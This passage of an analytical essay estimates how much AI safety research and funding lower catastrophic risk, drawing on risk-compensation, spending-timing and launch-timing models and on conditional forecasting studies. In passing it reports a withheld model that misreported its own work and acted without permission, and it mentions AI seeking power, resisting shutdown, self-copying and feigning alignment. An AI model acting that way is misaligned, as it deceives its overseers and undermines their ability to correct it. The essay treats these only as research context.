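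Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* gets a larger effect with a single developer and no race. If S is the amount of safety work and C is the capability the developer chooses, the probability of survival is e^(−C ÷ S). The developer values survival at C + v, where v is the value of life without advanced AI, and a catastrophe at zero. The developer's best choice is C = S − v, or zero if S is less than v. If v is zero, the probability of survival is e⁻¹, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If v is positive, more safety work lowers the probability of survival, because a developer that would have held back goes ahead. This continues until capability reaches an upper limit. The table sets v at 1 and the limit at 3.

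| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Trammell compares the pattern to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once aeroplanes were widely used, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

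A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI companies aren't holding back much, which puts them in the lower part of the table, where safety work helps. Technical research also gives developers a shared picture of the danger, the commenter added, which makes the most optimistic one less likely to press ahead alone. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint, but saw a good chance of that changing as systems become more dangerous. In most cases, he expects reduced caution to cancel only some of the benefit of safety work, in part because developers take time to respond. Some arguments that safety research raises the risk overall start from this model, but they hold only if the first few rows of the table describe real companies.

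Faster safety progress could also encourage developers to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. The faster that level rises, the more the equilibrium favours slowing down over racing, presumably because firms that slow down don't have to wait as long. But under one assumption about how the danger grows, the firms may still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can.

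To include these responses in the chain from money to risk, an estimator can multiply the result by 1 − o, where o is the share of the benefit that developers cancel. If o is 27%, the imaginary team's reduction falls from 0.75 basis points to 0.55. The estimator can't learn anything about o from a laboratory test on a fixed model, because the developer in the test had no chance to build something more capable. Cutting the alignment tax can raise both the chance of adoption, A, and o, so an estimate that includes only the rise in A will be too high. Trammell suggests looking for research that improves the safety of systems companies were already going to deploy, but not of more dangerous systems they would have held back.

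### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

Nobody has measured h, E or o directly. In September 2026, however, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and to work on the safety of future models instead. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, so its hL + E was above zero at the time, though the case doesn't show how far above.

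That is useful evidence against the view that no leading developer will ever accept an alignment tax. But OpenAI already had a recent model on sale, since GPT-6 Astra had launched earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers would also dislike the faults, which gave the company a commercial reason to wait. Waiting would be much harder for a company if the fault showed up only in a laboratory's tests or took a year to fix. A company that holds a model back from customers can also still use it for its own research, where much of the danger may lie.

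## Accounting for when powerful AI arrives

Developers can adopt a method only if it is ready in time, and nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. Most calculations so far have used a single deadline. An estimator can instead calculate the fall in risk for each of several possible dates and average the results, weighted by how likely each date is. The same research may be worth several times as much if powerful AI arrives in five years as if it arrives in thirty.

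### Early and late arrival

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt argued that scenarios in which AI arrives early seemed unlikely but might be neglected. Only people already working on safety could help in those scenarios, whereas many others would have had time to contribute if AI arrived late. If returns are logarithmic, an extra year of work is worth more when less work is done in total.

He called the next 20 years "soon" and the 50 years after that "later". To compare work aimed at each period, he multiplied three ratios, using the median answers from a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

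- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later.
- Work done today was 1.5 times as relevant to AI that arrives soon, because people have a better idea of what such systems will need.
- The safety problem would receive 10 times as much work in total if AI arrived later.

The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at later arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. Under the opposite assumption, where research attracts more research, the calculation depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on the total at the deadline. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on later arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

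The answers varied widely around the medians. Answers to the third question ran from 1.4 to 30, and combining the most extreme answers to all three gives a range of 0.12 to 153. The first ratio is also out of date, because "soon" meant by 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1. With the other answers unchanged, work on early-arrival scenarios would be 15 times as valuable under the first assumption and still three times as valuable under the second.

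The most useful projects also differ between the two periods. Cotton-Barratt thought that early arrival called for direct research, perhaps based on bold guesses about what the AI will look like, while late arrival left time to recruit people whose work would help decades later. An estimate for a training programme should therefore assume that the programme does little to reduce risk if powerful AI arrives before its graduates can contribute.

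### A model with every arrival date

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, replaced the two periods with a continuous range of dates. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year, the funder decides how much to spend on research (x), how much to spend on influence over AI developers (y), and how much to save. With their default inputs, the model is roughly

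dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

- M is the funder's capital, which grows at a rate r. The rate starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%.
- R is the stock of research. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% more research, and the stock loses 3% of its value each year.
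- I is the stock of influence, which fades by 25% a year. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, so c falls over time.
- S is preparedness, which combines the two stocks. γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one stock can replace the other.
- Q is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t. It follows an S-shaped curve, with l setting its steepness and S₀ its midpoint.
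- U adds up the chance of success over all arrival dates, weighted by their probability p(t). It also discounts later success by d, or 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work useless first.

The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes U. Cook and Corlouer varied the median arrival date of AGI and the difficulty of the problem. They set the difficulty by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately (25%, 10% or 4%) and the steepness of the curve. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as an approximate share of capital per year.

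| Median arrival of AGI | Easy (25%) | Medium (10%) | Hard (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending when AGI is near and the slowest when it is far off, because the funder starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, where extra preparedness achieves little. With decades available, a funder can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part, but a funder with eight years has no time to save.

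Actual spending in 2022 was at most 3% of capital. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median arrival date of 2030 for powerful AI, the best spending schedule scored 39% higher than spending 4% of capital a year indefinitely. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, it scored less than 2% higher.

The high rates depend on treating the inputs as known. When Cook later drew nearly all of them at random from ranges, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before then and 6% after. These results come from few samples.

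The best spending rates also depend on whether the money has other uses. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which spending peaks at 3% a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and 5% if it is ten years away. The funder in that model also values any money left after AGI arrives. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, as Cook and Corlouer do, and the best rates were much higher, sometimes reaching the whole budget at once. In both models, shorter timelines justify faster spending. If the field is spending too slowly, the next dollar spent on research now is worth more than a dollar saved for later.

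*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts of the arrival date. A funder who was nearly certain of a timeline with a median of 2027 when the right median was 2039, or the reverse, could raise U by 20–40% by switching to the right timeline. Changing the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing. An estimator who gives early and late arrival roughly even odds can therefore work on other inputs instead of refining the timeline.

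### The price per basis point in this model

Cook and Corlouer also calculated U for different starting budgets, which implies a price per basis point. Their default budget of $4 billion gives a U of 0.317. A budget 10% larger gives 0.332, so the extra $400 million buys 150 basis points at about $2.7 million each. A budget ten times the default gives 0.668, so the extra $36 billion costs about $10 million per basis point on average.

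| Increase in budget | Change in U | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million to $400 million | 0.044 to 0.092 | $0.8 million |
| $400 million to $2 billion | 0.092 to 0.219 | $1.3 million |
| $2 billion to $4 billion | 0.219 to 0.317 | $2.0 million |
| $4 billion to $4.4 billion | 0.317 to 0.332 | $2.7 million |
| $4.4 billion to $6 billion | 0.332 to 0.386 | $3.0 million |
| $6 billion to $40 billion | 0.386 to 0.668 | $12 million |

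The price rises with each row of the table, even though the success curve is S-shaped. This is probably because spending ten times as much on research in a year produces only twice as much research, and these diminishing returns outweigh the increasing returns on the lower half of the curve.

At $2.7 million, safety work looks almost three times as cost-effective as in the SoGive benchmark, which worked out at $7.4 million per basis point. Several adjustments would change the figure:

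- The money pays for influence as well as research, in roughly equal parts, so this is the price of a joint programme.
- The success curve covers only worlds where effort makes a difference. If those have a probability of one third, the price triples to $8 million.
- The 2% discount is large for the risk of other catastrophes. If the true risk is close to zero and AGI is 20 years away, the price falls to about $1.8 million.
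- The model leaves out research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness. If others would have solved the problem anyway, the price is too low.

The inputs are rough, since Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one and "sometimes no more". The $4 billion budget assumed that about 15% of the effective altruism community's money would go to AI safety. More than half of that money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Without his fortune, the same share would be about $2.3 billion, and the model's price would be closer to $2 million.

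Philip Trammell, whose model of risk compensation appeared in the previous section, found an error in an optional part of the model that adds a "fire alarm", a period when funders know that AGI is about to arrive and can still spend some of their money. Cook and Corlouer expected late research spending to achieve less, so they lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect of lowering the exponent depends on the units of money. If $100 million is entered as 100, in millions, the change reduces the calculated effect of spending from 100^0.3 = 4.0 to 100^0.05 = 1.3, as intended. If the same sum is entered as 0.1, in billions, the change raises the calculated effect from 0.1^0.3 = 0.5 to 0.1^0.05 = 0.9.

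Cook replied that the main results assume no fire alarm, as do the prices above, and that the model's use of millions should prevent the reversal. A later version would keep the exponent the same and multiply the result by a constant, which solves the problem. Trammell thought the model was a good place to start but that its mistakes made the numbers unreliable. Cook had not yet checked the other errors when replying. Trammell also pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond. Cook thought AI safety funders shared a goal closely enough to count as one funder. I would use the $2.7 million only as a rough indication of what these assumptions imply.

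### Research that takes time or loses its relevance

Researcher-years are not interchangeable if some of the work has to happen in sequence. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces 10 × 100^0.3 = 40 units of research, before any loss of relevance. Spending the same $1 billion in one year produces 1,000^0.3 = 8 units. Leaving all the spending to one late year therefore produces a fifth as much research, and an estimator who divides the budget by the cost of a researcher-year would miss this difference.

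Another input sets whether research gets easier or harder as the stock grows. Early results may make it easier by breaking the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. But it may get harder if progress comes to depend on a few questions that only a few people can answer, or if newcomers have more to learn first. Cook and Corlouer were unsure which effect is larger, so they assumed the two cancel out. When they tried each extreme, the best schedule involved faster spending in both cases. They had expected this for research that people can do in parallel, but the result for sequential research surprised them, and they did not explain it.

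Early research also has longer to go out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. That is a loss of about 4–16% a year over 28 years, faster than the 3% they assumed for research of all kinds. Research done in 2026 would keep 86% of its value until 2031 at a 3% annual loss, but 44% at 16%. An estimator can multiply the effect for each arrival date by the share of the research still relevant then.

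Gan compares these forces in a scenario covering the 18 months between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In this scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% without a pause. A laboratory can pause development for 12 months and use the computing power for safety research instead, but it must choose when. An early pause protects more of what follows, but a later one can use stronger models, and its results have less time to go out of date.

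| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge that stays useful until the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to do the research lowers the risk only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then by just three percentage points. Whether the knowledge lasts matters far more, because losing half of it doubles the remaining risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an estimator should worry less about a project's exact timing than about whether its results will apply to the next generation of models.

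### When people can choose the launch date

So far, this section has treated the arrival date as outside anyone's control. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait if they could launch a superintelligent system now, but each year of safety work would make the launch less risky. The drawback of waiting is that people keep dying of other causes, many of which such a system might cure.

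A simplified version of the model takes a few lines. Let m be the annual death rate from other causes, s the annual rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk, and p₀ the risk today. After t years, the launch risk is P = p₀e^(−st). The share of people alive today who live until the launch and also survive it is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))

Waiting slightly longer loses a fraction m of the people who would have survived the launch, which costs m × (1 − P). It also reduces the launch risk by s × P. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

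sP = m(1 − P), so P = m ÷ (m + s)

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, which makes m 2.5%. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 2.5 ÷ 12.5 = 20%. Falling from 50% to 20% takes ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 9.2 years. Bostrom's full formula also includes the years people live before the launch and gives about 9.5 years.

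This result means that measuring research in basis points of risk can miss its benefits. Suppose that a breakthrough lowers today's risk from 50% to 40%. It would still be best to launch when the risk reaches 20%, so the breakthrough only brings the launch forward by 2.2 years. That saves many lives, since about 5% of people would have died of other causes in that time, but it doesn't lower the risk at launch. If the risk were already below 20%, people would launch immediately, and the breakthrough would reduce the risk at launch by the full amount.

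Faster research lowers the launch risk, but it also leads people to launch sooner. Doubling s to 20% a year lowers the best launch risk to 11% and shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 7.5. If people still waited 9.2 years, the risk would fall to 8%, so the earlier launch cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Competition between developers had a similar effect in the previous section.

All of this depends on what m measures. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the same trade-off but defines m as the annual chance that humanity goes extinct from other causes. The table shows how much this changes the answer if the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year.

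| What waiting puts at risk | m | Best launch risk | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| A government that sees a 1% annual risk of its own destruction | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival (Binder) | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The middle row uses an invented rate to illustrate Binder's warning about selfish decision-makers. A safety technique that lowers the launch risk from 12% to 8% would lead this government to launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is 1%. Publishing the technique could therefore increase existential risk.

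Bostrom's answer gives weight only to people now alive. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their lives. They may want their children to be happy, or the world not to end. Another commenter argued that the moral assumption settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that the assumption was not his view all things considered, but could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally.

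A further objection, which Haggstrom makes in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable requirement for a launch. The objection about future generations is decisive for an estimate of existential risk. Such an estimate counts the loss of humanity's whole future, so m should be the rate of existential catastrophe from other causes, as in Binder's version.

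These models also assume that somebody can choose to wait for years. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If the risk fell by 10% a year, a three-month pause would lower a 50% risk to 48.8%. He expects safety progress to be much faster just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. If the risk fell by 10% a month then, three months would lower it to 37%. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Under that policy, research done years earlier would matter partly because it prepares people to use those months well.

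### Research done by AI systems

AI systems could add a lot to the research stock shortly before the deadline, but they could also bring the deadline closer. Cook and Corlouer treat safety research and AI capabilities as independent, which they list as a limitation. The relationship matters in the example from the section on difficulty, where the field had done 5,000 researcher-years of work and would reach 20,000 by the deadline. Suppose the field would do 8,000 of those researcher-years in the last two years, and AI makes some kinds of research ten times as fast during that period.

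| What AI speeds up | Stock at the deadline | Chance of success | Gain from 100 more researcher-years done today, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,000 | 18% | 6.6 |
| Safety research only | 92,000 | 38% | 1.4 |
| Capability research only | 12,800 | 12% | 10.2 |
| Both | 20,000 | 18% | 6.6 |

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, by a factor of ten, two years of capability progress take about ten weeks, and safety researchers get ten times as much done per week. They therefore finish the same amount of work before capabilities reach a given level as they would have without the speedup. The value of today's safety research thus depends on whether AI helps safety research more than capability research. An estimator who counts only the speedup in safety research will put the value of today's work too low.

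Gan's main scenario comes closest to the "capability research only" row. By the end of the scenario, capability research is ten times as fast for the same computing power, while a month of safety research at a given share of the laboratory's computing power produces the same amount of knowledge throughout. Gan mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but treats this as grounds for optimism rather than a number a regulator could use.

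AI labour could also add less because some research has to be done in sequence. Many copies of a model can work at once, but some may have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a person to check results. If research labour has the same diminishing returns as spending in Cook and Corlouer's model, ten times as much labour only doubles the output. The stock would then reach about 28,000 instead of 92,000, and 100 researcher-years today would be worth 4.7 basis points if the deadline stayed the same.

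Some research done today could make later safety research by AI more productive, for example by finding ways to check its results. In the "safety research only" row, AI produces the equivalent of 80,000 researcher-years of safety research. If 100 researcher-years of work today raised that output by 0.5%, it would add 400 researcher-years. That is worth 5.7 basis points, four times as much as adding 100 researcher-years directly. If AI never contributes much to safety research, the same work is worth almost nothing, so its value depends heavily on the forecast.

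## Asking forecasters what a research milestone would change

The models so far build the effect of research out of separate inputs, such as difficulty, adoption and timing. An estimator can instead ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if researchers reach some milestone, and for the probability if they don't. Answers of this kind are called conditional forecasts, because each one supposes that some other event has happened. If research raises the chance of the milestone by Δm, the fall in risk is

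ΔR = Δm × (risk without the milestone − risk with it)

This method replaces most of the steps in estimating how funding affects risk with two estimates that a forecaster can give in a few minutes. But it works only if the milestone itself causes the difference between the two estimates, and forecasters' answers usually reflect other factors too.

### The conditional trees study

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. Each then named events over the coming decades that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Fifteen of the experts named events related to alignment.

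The team turned the interviews into 75 questions, most with detailed rules for deciding the answer. After a quick first round, it kept 11 of these and added two popular questions from forecasting websites. Eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts, all concerned about AI, answered three or six questions each, so each question had only four to six expert answers. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. Before considering any of the events, the experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

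To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information (VOI), which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to a question to move their forecast. If c is the event, ¬c is its absence and U is extinction, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|¬c), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from the old one q. It is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The forecasters did not give P(U|¬c), but it follows from their other answers:

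P(U|¬c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) ÷ (1 − P(c))

The most informative possible question is whether extinction will happen, which has a VOI of −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)). McCaslin and colleagues divide each VOI by this maximum so that they can compare scores between people with very different starting probabilities. A score of 100% means that the answer to a question would settle whether extinction will happen, and 0% means that it would not change the person's probability of extinction.

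For example, suppose someone initially forecasts 16.8%, gives an event a 46% chance, and would raise their forecast to 25.2% if it happened. Their forecast must then fall to 9.6% if it doesn't. The VOI is 0.46 × 0.0226 + 0.54 × 0.0210 = 0.0217. The maximum is 0.453, so the question scores 4.8%.

### The alignment questions

The table shows results for the three questions closest to alignment. The relative risk is the risk of extinction if the event happens, divided by the overall risk.

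| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Relative risk | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | Experts | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |
| | Superforecasters | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% |
| High AI investment, low safety indicators, by 2070 | Experts | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| | Superforecasters | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that sought power, by 2050 | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
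| | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |

"No aligned AGI" was the experts' most informative question, yet the worked example above, which uses their average answers to it, gives a score of only 4.8%. McCaslin and colleagues scored each person separately and then averaged the scores, so some of the six experts who answered must have expected to change their minds far more than the averages suggest. With so few people, none of the differences in score between individual questions was statistically significant.

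Under the question's rules, aligned AGI exists if a single system meets four conditions. It must answer at least 90% of the questions correctly on a test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. It must do well on the best available alignment tests. Leading safety researchers' median confidence that it is aligned, and not just pretending to be, must be at least 75%. The first two conditions fall well short of what most people mean by AGI. The last depends on researchers' beliefs, which a deceptive system might manipulate. An aligned system could also exist alongside many unaligned ones, so the milestone doesn't imply that every developer has adopted a working method.

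"High AI investment, low safety indicators" is an event with two conditions, both judged soon after the world's total spending on computing power for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. Most of a panel of experts must strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. Mentions of AI safety in the US Congress must also stay well below mentions of Covid in 2021. If both conditions were met, the forecasting experts' relative risk of 4.2 would raise their probability of catastrophe from 16.8% to 71%. Research could affect only part of this event, which either a breakthrough in alignment or a successful political campaign would prevent.

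McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters whether OpenAI would announce by June 30, 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The question scored 0.28%, the highest of the ten they took from forecasting websites. On Metaculus, one of those websites, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* had 218 forecasters and a community forecast of 1% in mid-2026.

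An event this unlikely has a low value of information (VOI), however much it would achieve. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, gives the announcement a 1% chance, and thinks it would mean the risk was zero, the question still scores only 0.18%. VOI helps an estimator find the questions that people's forecasts depend on. It is a poor guide to which research to fund, because a project that raised the chance of an unlikely but very valuable breakthrough could be worth more than one aimed at the top-ranked question.

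Metaculus has also asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if OpenAI solves alignment by the deadline. In late 2024, the community's forecast was 1%. Without a matching forecast for the case where OpenAI doesn't solve it, we can't estimate how much solving alignment would change the risk. Even with both forecasts, whole percentages would be too coarse, because 1.4% and 0.6% differ by 80 basis points but both round to 1%.

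### What would change each side's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the conditional trees study, also brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions whose answers would settle some of their disagreement by 2030. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

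The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. An alignment breakthrough might therefore lower the concerned group's forecast a great deal but barely change the sceptics' forecast, which was only 0.12% to begin with.

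One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding one would worry the sceptics by confirming arguments they had considered too theoretical, while finding none would reassure the concerned group. But the answer to one of the strongest questions that will resolve by 2030 should narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points. The next few years therefore probably won't make it much easier for an undecided estimator to choose between the two groups' baselines.

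Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. A change in their peers' views could shift a forecast without changing the danger.

### Evidence and causes

The same problem affects "no aligned AGI". As in the worked example, the experts' averages imply a 25.2% risk without aligned AGI and 9.6% with it. The superforecasters' averages imply a 0.20% risk without it and 0.28% with it. These are rough estimates from group averages, since nobody forecast the risk with aligned AGI.

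If the experts' figures are read as cause and effect, each percentage point added to the chance of aligned AGI lowers the risk by 15.6 basis points. In the section on difficulty, 100 extra researcher-years raised the chance of success by 6.6 basis points. If that success meant reaching this milestone, the extra work would lower the risk by about one basis point. The same work would raise the risk by about half a microdoom by the superforecasters' figures.

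The superforecasters probably don't think aligning AGI makes extinction more likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the forecasters may have taken "no aligned AGI" to mean there would probably be no AGI at all. The table splits the forecasters' answer into three cases, using invented values that match their averages.

| What exists by 2070 | Chance | Risk of extinction | Contribution to the total |
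|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Only unaligned AGI | 4% | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| Aligned AGI | 66% | 0.28% | 0.18% |

Alignment research is meant to make AGI aligned in cases where it would otherwise be unaligned. With these values, doing so one percentage point more often lowers the risk by 1.4 basis points, although the simple comparison implies a slight rise. The experts' answer may also combine worlds without AGI and worlds with unaligned AGI. If 16 of their 46 percentage points were for a world without AGI and without any risk from it, the risk with unaligned AGI would be 39%, and each point moved from unaligned to aligned AGI would lower the risk by 29 basis points instead of 15.6.

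Other factors make the simple comparison overstate how much research lowers the risk. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and that aligned AGI makes no difference to the risk in either case. If they handle it well, the risk is 6%, and there is a 90% chance that someone builds aligned AGI. If they handle it badly, the risk is 27.6%, and the chance of aligned AGI is 18%. A forecaster with these beliefs would still give a 9.6% risk with aligned AGI and about 25% without it, which matches the experts' averages almost exactly. In this example, aligned AGI is a sign that governments and companies are handling AI well, and the risk is lower because of how they handle it.

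The experts probably think alignment itself lowers the risk, but their answers can't show by how much. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their trees to causes or ask the interviewees which links were causal. This was reasonable because they were looking for warning signs, and a good warning sign doesn't have to cause anything.

An experiment on biological risk shows how a research result can change forecasts of a risk without changing the risk itself. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work used in making viruses. The forecasters predicted the trial's result and the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The models helped less than most forecasters had expected. Among the 65 who answered a second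 survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecast probability fell by ten basis points, but the trial did not make an outbreak any less likely. An estimate of the trial's effect should count only the results of decisions that people make because of it, such as moving money to a more urgent problem.

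### Asking about an action

A question comes closer to measuring an effect if it describes something people do. In November 2020, forum readers were asked for the probability that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if everyone then working on alignment continued, and for the same probability if they all stopped that day. In the second case, those who stopped could still improve safety incidentally, but only as much as other AI researchers did.

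One respondent put the probability of catastrophe at 53% if the alignment community's work continued and 93% if it stopped, a difference of 40 percentage points. Another reader pointed out that this implied the community would prevent 43% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, while the chance of avoiding catastrophe without it was only 7%, including the chance that the companies building AI would solve the problem or that the danger wasn't real. The respondent had answered quickly. On reflection, he kept the 93%, because the people still working on the problem would be fewer, less capable and half-hearted, but he thought the 53% might be too optimistic.

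Others had trouble interpreting "stopped". One respondent started with 40% if the work continued and 70% if it stopped, then lowered the 70% to 60% because only the existing community would stop. That cut the community's implied effect from 30 percentage points to 20. Another had assumed that nobody would care about safety at all, and also lowered their estimate. In Clarke and colleagues' survey from the same year, the mean answers to a similar question differed by 9 percentage points.

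One of the 75 questions from the conditional trees interviews was also about the effect of research. It involves a hypothetical 2030 survey of the leaders of six alignment organisations, including Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. The leaders would estimate by what percentage research since 2022, by their organisations and independent researchers, had lowered the chance that anyone builds unaligned transformative AI before 2100. The event happens if the median answer is 10% or less and none of the organisations has won a top prize at a major machine learning conference.

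Even this wording is ambiguous, because a 10% decrease could be relative or absolute. The leaders would also be judging their own work. The question did not make the final 13, so nobody published a careful forecast of how its answer would change the risk.

The best template for a forecasting question about alignment may come from biosecurity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table shows the experts' median answers.

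| Supposition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would lower that year's risk by 85 basis points, cancelling nearly nine-tenths of the increase from AI.

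The last two rows are conditional on the same level of AI ability, so the difference between them doesn't include the chance that AI never becomes dangerous. The AGI question didn't hold ability constant. In an equivalent question about alignment, forecasters would assume that AGI arrives in a particular year and estimate the risk with and without a given method.

Some of the survey's 85 basis points may reflect other precautions, since a world that adopts strict safeguards may be more careful in other ways. The survey combines the two main safeguards, so the figure can't be divided between them. The figure also assumes that the safeguards are in force, so anyone evaluating a campaign for them would have to multiply it by how much the campaign raises the probability of adoption. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so only the survey's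 design can be applied to estimates of alignment research.

### Wording the questions

A question about a research grant is hard to answer directly because the effect is so small. In the earlier example, 100 researcher-years lowered the risk by about one basis point, and nobody can tell a 16.80% risk from a 16.79% one. It is better to ask separately how much the grant changes the chance of a milestone and how much the milestone changes the risk, then multiply the answers. For the effect of the milestone, one could ask:

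"Suppose a company builds AGI in 2040. In one world, a reliable method for detecting hidden goals in AI systems is available to every developer by 2038. In another, it is not. The two worlds are identical until 2038, and chance alone decides which has the method. What is the probability of an existential catastrophe before 2100 in each world?"

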